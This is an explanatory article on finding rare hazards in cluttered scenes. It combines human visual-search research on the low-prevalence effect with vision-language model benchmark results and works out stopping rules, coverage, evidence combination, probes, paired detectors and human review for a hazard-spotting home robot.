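Text makes the task much easier because a label such as "social security card" reveals the answer. Models also flag more objects when given text. Qwen3-Omni-Flash flagged an average of 8 objects per scene from text with 15 objects, and 0.2 from images. Converting camera images into lists of objects wouldn't give a robot the advantage of text, because the robot would have to recognise the card before it could label it.

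Extra reasoning improved results for nearly all the models that Wang and colleagues tested with images, but it often made results worse in the text benchmark. Longer reasoning is therefore a less reliable way to handle clutter than getting a better view.

### Letters among letters

Simulated rooms differ in many ways at once, so Farahnaz Wick used the simpler displays of laboratory psychology in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026). In the main task, a model had to say whether a display of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters contained a red T. The other letters were red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target.

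| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Half of the displays contained the target, so guessing would score 50%. The errors were mostly misses, with almost no false alarms, so GPT-4o answered "no" to nearly every display with 32 letters. When the target was the only red letter, every model scored 100% at every display size.

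*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that GPT-4o became less accurate at locating a 2 among 5s as the number of 5s increased, up to 99. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples raised accuracy substantially, even on images with more digits than the training images contained. Training on clutter also helped one of the robot arms that Rasouli and colleagues tested, raising its success rate in real cluttered scenes from 47% to 65%.

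The newer models' scores don't show that the models are safe. Wick ran 25 trials for each combination of display size and target presence, so 98% means one error in 50 displays. If that error was a miss, the model missed one of 25 targets, a miss rate of 4% with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 20%. Targets were also far more common than hazards in a home, and none of the tests varied how often targets appeared.

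Wick also measured effort by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer. People searching for this kind of target take about 9 milliseconds longer per added item when the target is present and 26 when it is absent, because they have to check more of the display to rule it out. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 5.0 more tokens per added item when the target was present and 2.9 more when it was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 also added more tokens per item when the target was present, but it used very few in either case.

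The models may never search the display item by item, or they may do so but write more when they have a target to confirm. The reversal of the human pattern also depends on the task. When GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls, it used 12.5 more tokens per additional letter when the T was absent and 3.8 more when it was present, so the increase was larger on absent trials, as it is in humans. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and answered correctly every time.

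A model can also use few tokens and make many errors. When asked whether a display of vertical bars included a tilted one, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly said yes for 49 of 100 displays that had none. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these displays but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when looking for a vertical bar among tilted ones. An engineer can't tell from the number of tokens whether a model has searched a scene properly.

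Neither model tended to miss later targets after finding the first. When asked to count between one and four Ts, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, with no tendency to undercount. But the targets were identical, and people miss the fewest later targets in that case. No one has yet tested whether a model that has found a lancet is more likely to overlook a medical record.

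### A procedure for stopping

People often stop searching too soon when targets are rare, because their quitting threshold falls. A robot's designer can write the stopping rule down:

1. Divide the scene into areas and keep a record of which ones the camera has seen well enough to show a target.
2. Set a minimum number of views, and don't allow the answer "absent" before the robot has taken them and covered every area.
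3. Where the evidence is doubtful, move closer or change the angle.
4. Combine the evidence from all the looks, allowing for errors they share, and stop when it is strong enough in either direction.
5. After a find, report it and finish searching the rest of the scene.
6. If the robot reaches its limit on looks without a clear result, report "not fully checked" and name the area.

The minimum in the second step is essential when hazards are rare. In the example home, the chance of a hazard is 0.1% before the robot has looked at anything, so a robot programmed to stop when the chance is below 1% would declare every table safe without taking a photograph. The stopping rule should therefore depend on how much the robot has seen and what the images show, as well as on the final probability.

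### Measure coverage

Coverage is the share of possible hiding places that the robot has seen in enough detail. If coverage is C and the detector misses a share m of the targets it has covered, the overall miss rate is

1 − C(1 − m)

With 80% coverage, cutting m from 10% to 0.4% lowers the overall miss rate only from 28% to about 20%, so uncovering the hidden fifth of the room would help more.

The engineer should define "enough detail" as a minimum number of pixels on the target. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, the 5 mm tip of a needle is about 4 pixels long from 2 metres away and about 28 from 30 cm. If the software shrinks images before the model receives them, the engineer should count pixels in the smaller image. By this standard, an area seen only from across the room counts as uncovered for needles, though it may be covered for knives.

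Covering an area with the camera doesn't guarantee that the model examines it. Marking the image into strips is a simple aid. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* added three horizontal lines to each image and told the model to scan it in order. GPT-4o's average search score on flat displays of 20 to 50 objects rose from 0.48 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The instruction alone was not enough. Sending each strip or area as a separate enlarged image is a stronger version of the same idea, but it gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so the engineer has to set the threshold again.

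Inspections also go out of date. A visitor can leave a lancet on a table five minutes after the robot has checked it, so the record should include the time each area was last inspected. The robot also needs to look for hazards from its own actions just before each action.

### How much another look is worth

Suppose the robot takes n looks, each with the same d′, and averages the evidence. The distance between the two peaks stays the same, but the average is less noisy than a single look. If the errors in any two looks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of one look. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

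combined d′ = d′ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With four independent looks, ρ is 0 and d′ doubles from 3 to 6. With ρ = 0.5, it rises only to 3.8. Adding more looks of the same kind cannot raise it above the single-look d′ divided by √ρ, which is 4.2 here. The table shows the example robot's results when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and the threshold is the best one for each d′.

| Looks | Combined d′ | Miss rate | False alarms |
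|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 23% | 2.3 a day |
| Four, ρ = 0.5 | 3.8 | 10% | 1.2 a day |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 6% | 0.8 a day |
| Four, independent | 6 | 0.4% | 1 in two weeks |

Errors correlate when looks share a cause, such as a napkin that covers the needle in all four photographs. A view from the opposite side, under different light or with another kind of sensor should share fewer errors. A closer view can also help by raising the d′ of the look. One close view with a d′ of 4 would be more useful than four correlated looks from across the room.

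The engineer can estimate ρ by photographing each staged scene from several positions and correlating the detector's scores between positions. The engineer has to do this separately for scenes with and without a hazard, because the difference between the two groups will otherwise create a correlation.

### Stop when the evidence is strong enough

Taking four looks at every bare table would waste time. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the number of looks depends on what the robot has found so far. The robot adds up the log likelihood ratios from its looks. It raises an alarm if the total passes an upper limit, answers "absent" if it passes a lower one, and otherwise looks again. If m and f are the highest acceptable miss and false-alarm rates, the limits are approximately

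upper = ln[(1 − m)/f]

lower = ln[m/(1 − f)]

Suppose a family accepts a 1% miss rate and one false alarm a day, so m is 0.01 and f is 0.005. The limits are 5.3 and −4.6. If looks are independent and each has a d′ of 3, the robot can clear about half of harmless scenes after one look, and it needs about 1.7 looks on average. A robot that always took the same number of looks would need three to achieve the same error rates. The minimum number of views still applies, so a robot that must take at least two would save less.

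If the robot adds the ratios when errors correlate, it counts the same evidence more than once. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* derives the correct total for two looks, which is the sum divided by 1 + ρ. For n equally reliable and equally correlated looks, the divisor becomes 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The correction can be large. If a glint looks like a needle in four photographs, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 10,000 and raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to 91%. If the correlation between photographs is ρ = 0.5, the combined ratio is only about 40 and the probability is about 4%. A 4% probability might still justify asking the carer, but not stopping the robot's work.

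Correlation between looks can also make it impossible to meet both of the family's limits. Meeting both requires a combined d′ of 4.9, but with ρ = 0.5 no number of similar looks can raise it above 4.2. Even at 4.2, keeping the miss rate at 1% would mean five or six false alarms a day. The robot needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get by lifting the napkin or asking the carer to check underneath. The limit on looks in the sixth step prevents it from circling the table indefinitely.

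When the robot finds something, it ends the test for that object but keeps searching. The software can mask the lancet in later images, much as experimenters removed the first target from the display, and start a new evidence total for each remaining area. If it kept one total for the whole table, the strong evidence from the lancet would already have triggered an alarm, and nothing would make the robot look for the second one.

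## Judge the remedies borrowed from human screening

Engineers can write a stopping rule into a robot's software, but nobody can do that with a person, so psychologists have tried less direct ways of getting people to miss fewer rare targets. Most have failed. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested seven. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding other, more common targets. The only method that raised the hit rate for rare targets was inserting short bursts of displays in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. It also raised the false-alarm rate.

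A remedy's value to an engineer depends on what it changes in people. If it only moves the criterion, a conventional detector doesn't need it, because changing the threshold has the same effect immediately. The remedy might help a VLM that answers only "yes" or "no", since that model has no threshold to adjust and its criterion may depend on the text it has processed. A remedy that raises d′ could help any machine that shares the weakness it corrects in people.

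| Remedy | Main change in people | Machine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets | Criterion, sometimes d′ too | Resampled training data, or positive examples in the prompt |
| Probes | More hits, mainly for the probed type of target | Staged test objects |
| False feedback | Criterion | A training penalty or prompt that stresses misses |
| Forced delay | Search time only | More processing of the same image |
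| Double reading | Criterion or d′, depending on how the pair works | Two or more detectors |
| Similarity search | No yes/no decision to make | Ranking objects by how suspicious they look |

### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the 2007 experiment that worked. People practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which held a target, and then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback. The miss rate was no higher at 2% prevalence than in the bursts, but people also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The method adds a lot of work, with 400 extra images for every 1,000 real ones, and the effect of a burst seems to fade within a few dozen images.

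Two later studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts raised d′ as well. The airport screeners examined five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect of bursts to a change in how often people expect targets to appear.

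A frozen detector has no such expectation, so showing it 40 staged needles in a row doesn't change its response to the next table. The nearest equivalent is to resample the training data so that the network sees hazards more often. This makes the network report hazards on weaker evidence, but correcting its scores for prevalence does the same without retraining. Resampling may still help the network learn what needles look like, but if it repeats the same 50 needles, the network may memorise them. New photographs are more likely to raise d′.

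With a VLM, the engineer can put several photographs of hazardous rooms in the prompt, each labeled with the correct answer. The human explanation might carry over here, since Laubrock found that stating the prevalence shifted the criterion of text models. Suppose a log of uneventful days has pushed the robot's c to 1.17, so that it misses 37% of hazards. Examples that brought c back to 0 would cut the miss rate to 6.7% but raise false alarms from about 5 a week to 13 a day, as lowering the threshold would. The software can include the examples in every prompt, so their effect need not wear off as that of a burst does, though a growing log might dilute it.

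If the software can read the model's token probabilities, changing the threshold takes fewer resources than using examples, and its effects are easier to predict. Otherwise, examples may be the best control available. The diagnostic experiment described earlier can test whether they work.

### Probes in human screening

Bursts interrupt real work for minutes at a time, whereas a probe, a known target inserted among real cases, takes up only one case. Many countries require probes at airports, where the practice is called threat image projection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard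 must take remedial training.

Earlier research found that detection improved more at airports that adopted the system than at those that didn't, and that screeners considered the work more engaging. Differences between the airports may explain part of that improvement. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the US government restricts access to the performance data.

Becker and colleagues tested probes directly. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays at 10% prevalence, without feedback. Before or after this set, they searched another 250 such displays. For about half of the students, this additional set had 50 probes scattered through it, each followed by feedback, which raised the overall prevalence to 25%. The other students got a single burst of 50 displays instead of the scattered probes. Both methods raised the hit rate for real targets by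 similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. People took about 8% longer to answer "absent".

In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every probe showed the same letter, people found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Similarly, in the 2007 research, a common tool helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun.

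Eye tracking suggests this is because the probes guided where people looked, with little effect on how they judged an item once they saw it. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to report did not change reliably. People also tended to look first at items that resembled the letter they had seen in most of the probes.

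A fourth experiment removed the feedback for some participants, and the probes still helped. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They recommend feedback anyway, because without it people miss about 30% of the probes and learn nothing from the ones they miss.

Becker and colleagues suspect that probes raise d′, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate it. A small criterion shift could also have gone unnoticed. In the fourth experiment, hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If only the criterion moved, a false-alarm rate that began at 1% would have risen to about 1.6%, less than one extra false alarm per person.

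Results with harder targets are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested probes against double screening, in which two people judge each image and a third settles disagreements. In the probe condition, only one observer judged each test image. The time this saved went to extra images that all contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about the extra targets and why they were there.

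When the targets were faint letters, the probe condition had a more liberal criterion and perhaps a slightly higher d′. The researchers then used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. False alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with double screening. They advised against a clinical trial. The experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers, but it shows how easy targets can make a remedy look better than it is.

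### Probes for a machine

Engineers can use probes to measure a robot's miss rate or to change its behaviour, and the two uses need different procedures. Staged needles can show how often a frozen detector misses needles, but they can't make it search better, because a frozen detector has no expectations that they could change. If engineers then train the detector on the needles it missed, its sensitivity (d′) may rise, but they will need different needles to test it.

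If a VLM reads its own log, probes in the log can change the miss rate that the engineer is trying to measure. Suppose the engineer stages two hazards a day in the example home and the log records them. The share of inspections with a hazard rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Suppose also that the log affects the model as strongly as a stated prevalence affected Laubrock's most responsive base model.

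| | c | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes in the log | 1.17 | 37% | 5 a week |
| Two probes a day in the log | 0.77 | 23% | 2.3 a day |

An engineer who ran probes for a month and then stopped would report a miss rate of 23% for a robot that would go on to miss 37%. The software can avoid this distortion by restoring the log after each probe, so that the model never reads about earlier probes. If the engineer wants the probes to make the model more alert, they have to stay in the log and continue for as long as the robot is in use. The measured miss rate then applies only to a robot that is still being probed.

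The probes also have to cover every important type of target, because staged needles can't be used to estimate how often the robot misses medical records. If the probes are meant to change a VLM's behaviour, the experiments with letters suggest that staging needles might not make it any better at finding records either, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Probes that are easier to see than real hazards make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose the detector has a d′ of 3 for real lancets but 4 for the brightly coloured dummies that a tester leaves on open surfaces. At the neutral threshold, it misses 0.6% of the dummies and 6.7% of the lancets. The gap widens if the engineer uses the dummies to choose a threshold. A threshold that misses 5% of dummies produces fewer than two false alarms a day, but it misses 26% of real lancets. If the dummies are too hard to see, the engineer will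 set the threshold too low. With a d′ of 2 for the dummies, a threshold that misses 5% of them would raise about 72 false alarms a day.

Adding targets digitally, as airport software does, creates another risk because a neural network may detect pasted edges or mismatched lighting that people don't notice. The engineer can check for this by pasting teaspoons and pens into other images in the same way. If the detector raises more alarms for pasted spoons than for photographed ones, it is partly detecting the editing.

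In a home, a probe should be a harmless dummy that someone removes after the test. The software should also intercept the alarms it triggers. Otherwise, with two probes a day, about ten in every eleven correct alarms would come from a dummy, and a carer might soon treat every alarm as a test.

### False feedback, rewards and pledges

People who believe they are missing many targets become more willing to report one. In an earlier study, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. Hits and false alarms both rose. Participants also earned points for correct answers, which makes the effect of the feedback hard to isolate.

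*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) tested false feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed cancer. After each block, some were told that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people who got no feedback. Their criterion moved and they took longer to answer "absent", but d′ did not change reliably. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no reliable effect.

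In a second experiment, people received false feedback that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms rose again, but misses did not fall reliably. Asking searchers to make fewer of both errors doesn't help them tell cancers from other tissue.

The closest machine counterpart would be to label some safe rooms "hazard" during training. If a fifth of safe rooms were mislabeled this way, a well-trained model's score for a room with a true hazard probability of P would become 0.2 + 0.8P. That raises every score without changing the order of the rooms, so changing the threshold could achieve the same result. The wrong labels would also make the training data noisier.

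For a VLM without usable scores, the engineer can state in the prompt how bad a miss really is compared with a false alarm, for example that a missed needle is as bad as 100 needless checks, and measure how hits and false alarms change. Falsely telling the model that it has been missing 40% of hazards might also move its criterion, but isn't necessary. A model may not convert "100" into the right threshold, so the wording needs testing like any other prompt change.

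Rewards can make people prioritise rare targets without deceiving them. Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave more points for finding rarer targets, which weakened the effect of rarity but didn't remove it, even though the rarest target earned seven times as many points as the most common. Half of all displays contained a target, so the test conditions were very different from those in a home.

An engineer can reward a detector for finding hazards by penalising misses more heavily in training. This shifts the criterion, as lowering the threshold would. It may also change what the network learns, so it is worth trying if d′ is low, but the engineer should compare results at equal false-alarm rates to avoid mistaking a criterion shift for better detection.

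Kunar and colleagues also tried motivating people. Those who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer letters and had a higher d′, but signing made no difference with mammograms. Reading a passage about the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers, with no reliable rise in false alarms. These remedies presumably work by making people try harder. A conventional detector does the same amount of computation on every image, and an engineer who wants a VLM to reason for longer can often change a setting instead of trying to motivate it.

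### Slower and divided search

Forcing people to slow down doesn't help much. When Wolfe and colleagues gave out "speeding tickets" for fast answers, people took longer, but their accuracy, criterion and d′ stayed the same. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* suggests they had already decided and were waiting to answer. Showing half the display one second before the rest didn't help either.

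Even looking at more items may not reduce the extra misses that rarity causes. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, interrupted a search for letters with a task that encouraged people to notice small details. People then looked at more items than they did after a task that encouraged them to see the whole, but rarity increased their misses just as much.

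A delay gives a machine no new evidence either. The useful counterpart of a slower search is another view.

A more ambitious remedy is to show people where they have already looked. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested this with pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, edited so that Waldo appeared in only 10% of them. The d′ values here come from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

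| Feedback | Hit rate without and with it | False-alarm rate without and with it | d′ without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey areas clear when people look at them | 65.3%, 75.5% | 15.2%, 11.6% | 1.4, 1.9 |
| Areas turn grey after people look at them | 65.9%, 53.4% | 9.2%, 10.0% | 1.7, 1.4 |
| Grey areas clear in a fixed order | 71.0%, 59.1% | 21.9%, 27.0% | 1.3, 0.8 |

The first version seemed to work, but the other two made people perform worse. Neither of the eye-controlled versions improved accuracy when people searched for a T among Ls. In the second version, returns to areas people had already seen fell from 30% of cases to 13%. Each area of a Waldo picture held several figures, so someone could examine one figure, leave the area, and never come back to find Waldo.

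A robot that keeps a map of searched areas could make the same mistake. If the software marks a crowded shelf as covered after one look, it won't send the robot back to find a lancet between the bottles. The map should record which objects the robot has seen clearly, and the software should let the robot return to an area when the evidence is doubtful.

Dividing the work by type of target has better support. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite research in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for one type than when one person searched for all of them. Searching for several types at once is harder for people, probably because the mental images of the targets interfere with each other. An engineer can do the same with a separate detector or VLM prompt for each type of hazard.

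A conventional detector doesn't have to hold targets in working memory, so the human explanation may not apply, and dividing the search can increase false alarms. Suppose five specialised detectors replace one general detector, and all six have a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold, which gives each a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. If the specialists' errors are independent, 29% of harmless inspections will end in an alarm. Raising every threshold enough to bring the total back to 6.7% would make each specialist miss 21% of its own hazards. To match the general detector's miss rate of 6.7% as well, each specialist would need a d′ of about 3.7, so specialists are worth having only if specialisation raises their d′ at least that far.

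### Double reading and pairs of detectors

Many breast-screening services have two people read every mammogram. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* (Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips) tested it with people who had no medical training, using a set of mammograms in which 2% contained a cancer. Some pairs sat together and agreed on each answer. Others worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted an alarm from either person as an alarm from the pair.

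Both arrangements reduced misses. Pairs in separate rooms missed no targets, although each pair saw only 20 rare ones, all showing the same mass. Their improvement came from a looser criterion, as expected when either person can report a target. Pairs who sat together became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, but their criterion did not differ reliably from that of people working alone.

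Wolfe and colleagues tested this with luggage images in 2007 and found only a small benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that two people together did no better than the better of the two alone. Its participants couldn't correct accidental responses, which may be part of the reason. Some targets are also hard for everybody. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes misses caused by chance from those that recur when people see the same display again. If chance makes someone miss a target 20% of the time, two independent attempts both miss it only 4% of the time, but adding more people doesn't help with a target that nobody can see.

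The same arithmetic applies to detectors. At the best threshold when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the example detector misses 23% of hazards and raises 2.3 false alarms a day. Suppose an equally good second detector runs alongside it, with independent errors, and either one can raise an alarm. The pair misses a hazard only when both detectors do, so its miss rate is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%. False alarms nearly double, to 4.6 a day, because the detectors rarely raise the same one.

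Part of that improvement comes from accepting more false alarms, which a single detector could also do with a lower threshold. A fair comparison therefore uses arrangements that raise the same number of false alarms. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the detectors' errors are independent.

| Correlation between errors | False alarms a day | Miss rate, alarm if either detector alarms | Miss rate, average of both scores | Miss rate, one detector with a lower threshold |
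|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 5% | 1% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 15% | 14% | 18% |

A second detector is very useful if its errors are independent of the first's. At a correlation of 0.8, it lowers the miss rate by only three or four percentage points compared with moving the first detector's threshold. Averaging the scores beats the either-one rule in every row because two scores just below the threshold may together be enough evidence for an alarm. If a VLM gives only "yes" or "no", the either-one rule may be the only choice for a pair.

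A third detector can settle disagreements, as a third reader does in some breast-screening services. With three independent detectors at the same threshold, the miss rate would be 14% and false alarms would fall to about one every 12 days. Both error rates are lower than a single detector's, but this remedy too depends on the detectors making independent errors.

Pairs of people who sit together can discuss what they see, but it is safer to collect two VLMs' judgements separately and combine them in software than to let the models exchange answers. In video experiments by Suresh and colleagues, models relied less on the images when their context held their own earlier replies. Another model's reply might have the same effect.

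### Check whether two models miss the same hazards

Two detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to share errors. If the photographs include no lancets with transparent caps, both may miss them. Two copies of one network started from different random values differ less than two networks trained on different data, and two cameras can differ in ways that software changes cannot reproduce.

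The winning entry in RARE25, the competition to detect early cancer, gives some idea of how strongly models' errors can correlate. It combined 40 models and had a d′ of about 2. If their errors were independent, each model would have needed a d′ of only 0.3, barely better than guessing. If each had a d′ of 1.5, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.55 to produce the same result. This rough calculation assumes equally good models and bell curves of equal width, but the errors clearly weren't independent.

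Models from different companies can fail in different ways. In Wick's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 often reported a tilted bar that wasn't there, and GPT-5.5 never did. In the privacy test by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to overlook sensitive items, whereas Qwen3-Omni-Flash tended to notice them without calling them sensitive. Pairing models that fail differently might catch more than either model alone, but both could still miss the same item, such as a half-hidden card. And if an alarm from either model counts, the pair raises every false alarm that the worse model does.

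The engineer can measure how much the two detectors' misses overlap by running both on the same staged hazards. Suppose each misses about 70 of 300 needles. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same needle about 16 times. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 33, and with 0.8, to about 46. The engineer can also use the needles that both detectors miss to work out what kind of new training image or sensor might help. A second detector that misses more needles than the first can still be the better one to add if it misses different needles.

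### Rank the most suspicious object first

In similarity search, people always pick the item that looks most like the target, even when no target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. People given ordinary instructions missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare, but the researchers detected no such difference when people used similarity search.

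The method avoids misses caused by a strict criterion because people never have to decide whether a target is there. But it also makes them mark an object in every harmless bag. In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore had people click on the most T-like object and then say whether it was a T. The low-prevalence effect returned, because people were less willing to call the object a T when Ts were rare. The same happened with road videos. People could point to the most hazardous place however rare hazards were, but they were less likely to say they would need to respond when hazards were rare.

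A robot can make good use of the first step because it can move closer to each suspect instead of stopping everything. The first step also solves the problem of where to look, which the privacy test left open because the experimenters had already chosen where to take the closer views. Suppose a table holds a lancet and 20 harmless objects, and the detector separates the lancet from the harmless objects with a d′ of 3. The lancet will get the highest score 84% of the time and one of the three highest 96% of the time.

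Suppose the robot then takes a close look at the three highest-ranked objects, with a d′ of 4 and errors independent of those in the first look. If every table were this cluttered and the family accepted one false alarm a day, the robot would miss about 18% of lancets. With a single look from a distance and the same limit on false alarms, it would miss 68%. Much of the gain comes from the better view, but ranking makes that view practical by reducing the number of objects to inspect closely from 21 to three.

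Conventional detectors already produce the scores needed for ranking. For a VLM, the engineer can replace "Is there a needle?" with "Which object looks most like a needle, and where is it?" A model that tends to answer "no" then can't rule out the whole table in one answer. The model may name an object that isn't there, so the software should crop the image to the reported location and check it.

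The second step needs as much care with a VLM as with people. If the VLM judges the enlarged object with 200 "no hazard" log entries in its context, its criterion for reporting a hazard may be as strict as before. To avoid this, the software can send the enlarged image to a separate detector with a fixed threshold, or to the VLM in a new conversation without the log.

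## Decide what human reviewers can add

A person can also make the final decision about a suspicious object. The operator of a home robot could have someone check only the scenes that triggered an alarm, all scenes with the robot's marks added, or a sample of the scenes the robot cleared.

| What the person reviews | Can remove false alarms? | Can find hazards the machine missed? | Scenes a day in the example home |
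|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | Yes | No | 2 or 3 |
| Every scene, with marks | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| A sample of cleared scenes | No | Only those in the sample | The operator chooses |

No reviewer of photographs can find a needle that the camera never saw.

### A reviewer who sees only alarms

When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the example detector's best threshold misses 23% of hazards and raises 2.3 false alarms a day. About 1 alarm in 16 is real, so the reviewer also faces rare targets. If the reviewer rejects a share r of the real alarms, the pair catches

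H × (1 − r)

of all hazards. With r at 30%, this is 0.77 × 0.7, or about 54%. The detector alone would have caught 77%.

The 30% miss rate is an assumption. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same rate among radiologists in normal clinical work. Targets are more common among the robot's alarms than in a screening clinic, so a reviewer might do better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people in the 2005 luggage experiment missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence. At that miss rate, the pair would catch about 65%.

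In return for the lost hazards, the reviewer spares the carer some false alarms. Let s be the share of false alarms that the reviewer rejects. For each alarm, the reviewer's mistakes cost PPV × r × M on average and the correct rejections save (1 − PPV) × s × A, so the review reduces total harm only if

r/s < (A/M) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The right-hand side is about 0.15 here, so even a reviewer who rejects every false alarm must reject fewer than 15% of real alarms to reduce total harm. If the reviewer rejects 30% of real alarms, total harm over 100,000 inspections rises from about 3,500 units to 4,600, without counting the reviewer's time. Lowering the detector's threshold helps only to a limited extent, because the detector and this reviewer together can catch at most 70% of hazards.

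This comparison assumes that a carer who receives an alarm goes to the table and finds the needle. A reviewer who inspects the table in person might reject very few real alarms, but one who judges from a small photograph on a phone might reject many.

### A person who sees every scene

Hospitals have long used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas of an image for a radiologist to examine. A person who looks at every image can in principle find what the software missed, but the marks change how people search.

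Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested this with 24 people who had no medical training. Each person looked for one type of cancer in 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which showed cancer, and in another 200, half of which did. Of every 100 mammograms with cancer, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. Another 24 people did a similar task without boxes.

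| | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box somewhere else | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| No boxes in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were rare, people used to the boxes missed an unmarked cancer more than twice as often as people who had never had help. Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance. Fatigue may explain part of the difference, since the group with boxes searched five times as many images at low prevalence, over several sessions.

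If a reviewer of the robot's scenes made errors at these rates, the robot and reviewer together would catch 0.77 × 94.4% + 0.23 × 74.2%, or about 90% of hazards. That is much better than the robot alone, but an unaided person would also catch about 90%, so the robot's marks would add nothing. At these error rates, marks reduce a person's misses only if they cover more than about 77% of targets, which is almost exactly the example detector's hit rate.

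The pattern was different in another experiment by Kunar and colleagues with harder targets, where people looked for eight kinds of mass, four of them cancerous. At low prevalence, the aided group missed 16% of the cancers on images without a box, no more than the 20% that an unaided group missed. They missed 24% when the box was in the wrong place. They also raised false alarms on 32% of healthy images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% for the unaided group. So marks can also make people too willing to report a target.

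Reviewing every scene also takes time and reduces privacy. At five seconds a scene, reviewing the example home would take about 17 minutes a day, and a stranger might see 73,000 pictures of it a year. If reviewers checked only the alarms, they would see about 900 pictures a year.

### Marks that end a search early

People may miss unmarked targets because they stop looking too soon. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, had 163 people look for a T among Ls in noisy displays of 12 letters. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. In displays with a T, a red circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for a second group and 25% of the time for a third, and surrounded an L the rest of the time.

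| | No circles | Mostly reliable circles | Mostly unreliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time on displays with a circle but no T | 4.4 seconds (no circle shown) | 3.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

Reliable circles helped overall, but they made people worse at finding the Ts that the circles missed. People with reliable circles also took less time, 3.5 seconds, when no circle appeared, so they seem to have searched faster in general. A more accurate detector could likewise make its reviewer worse at catching its remaining errors.

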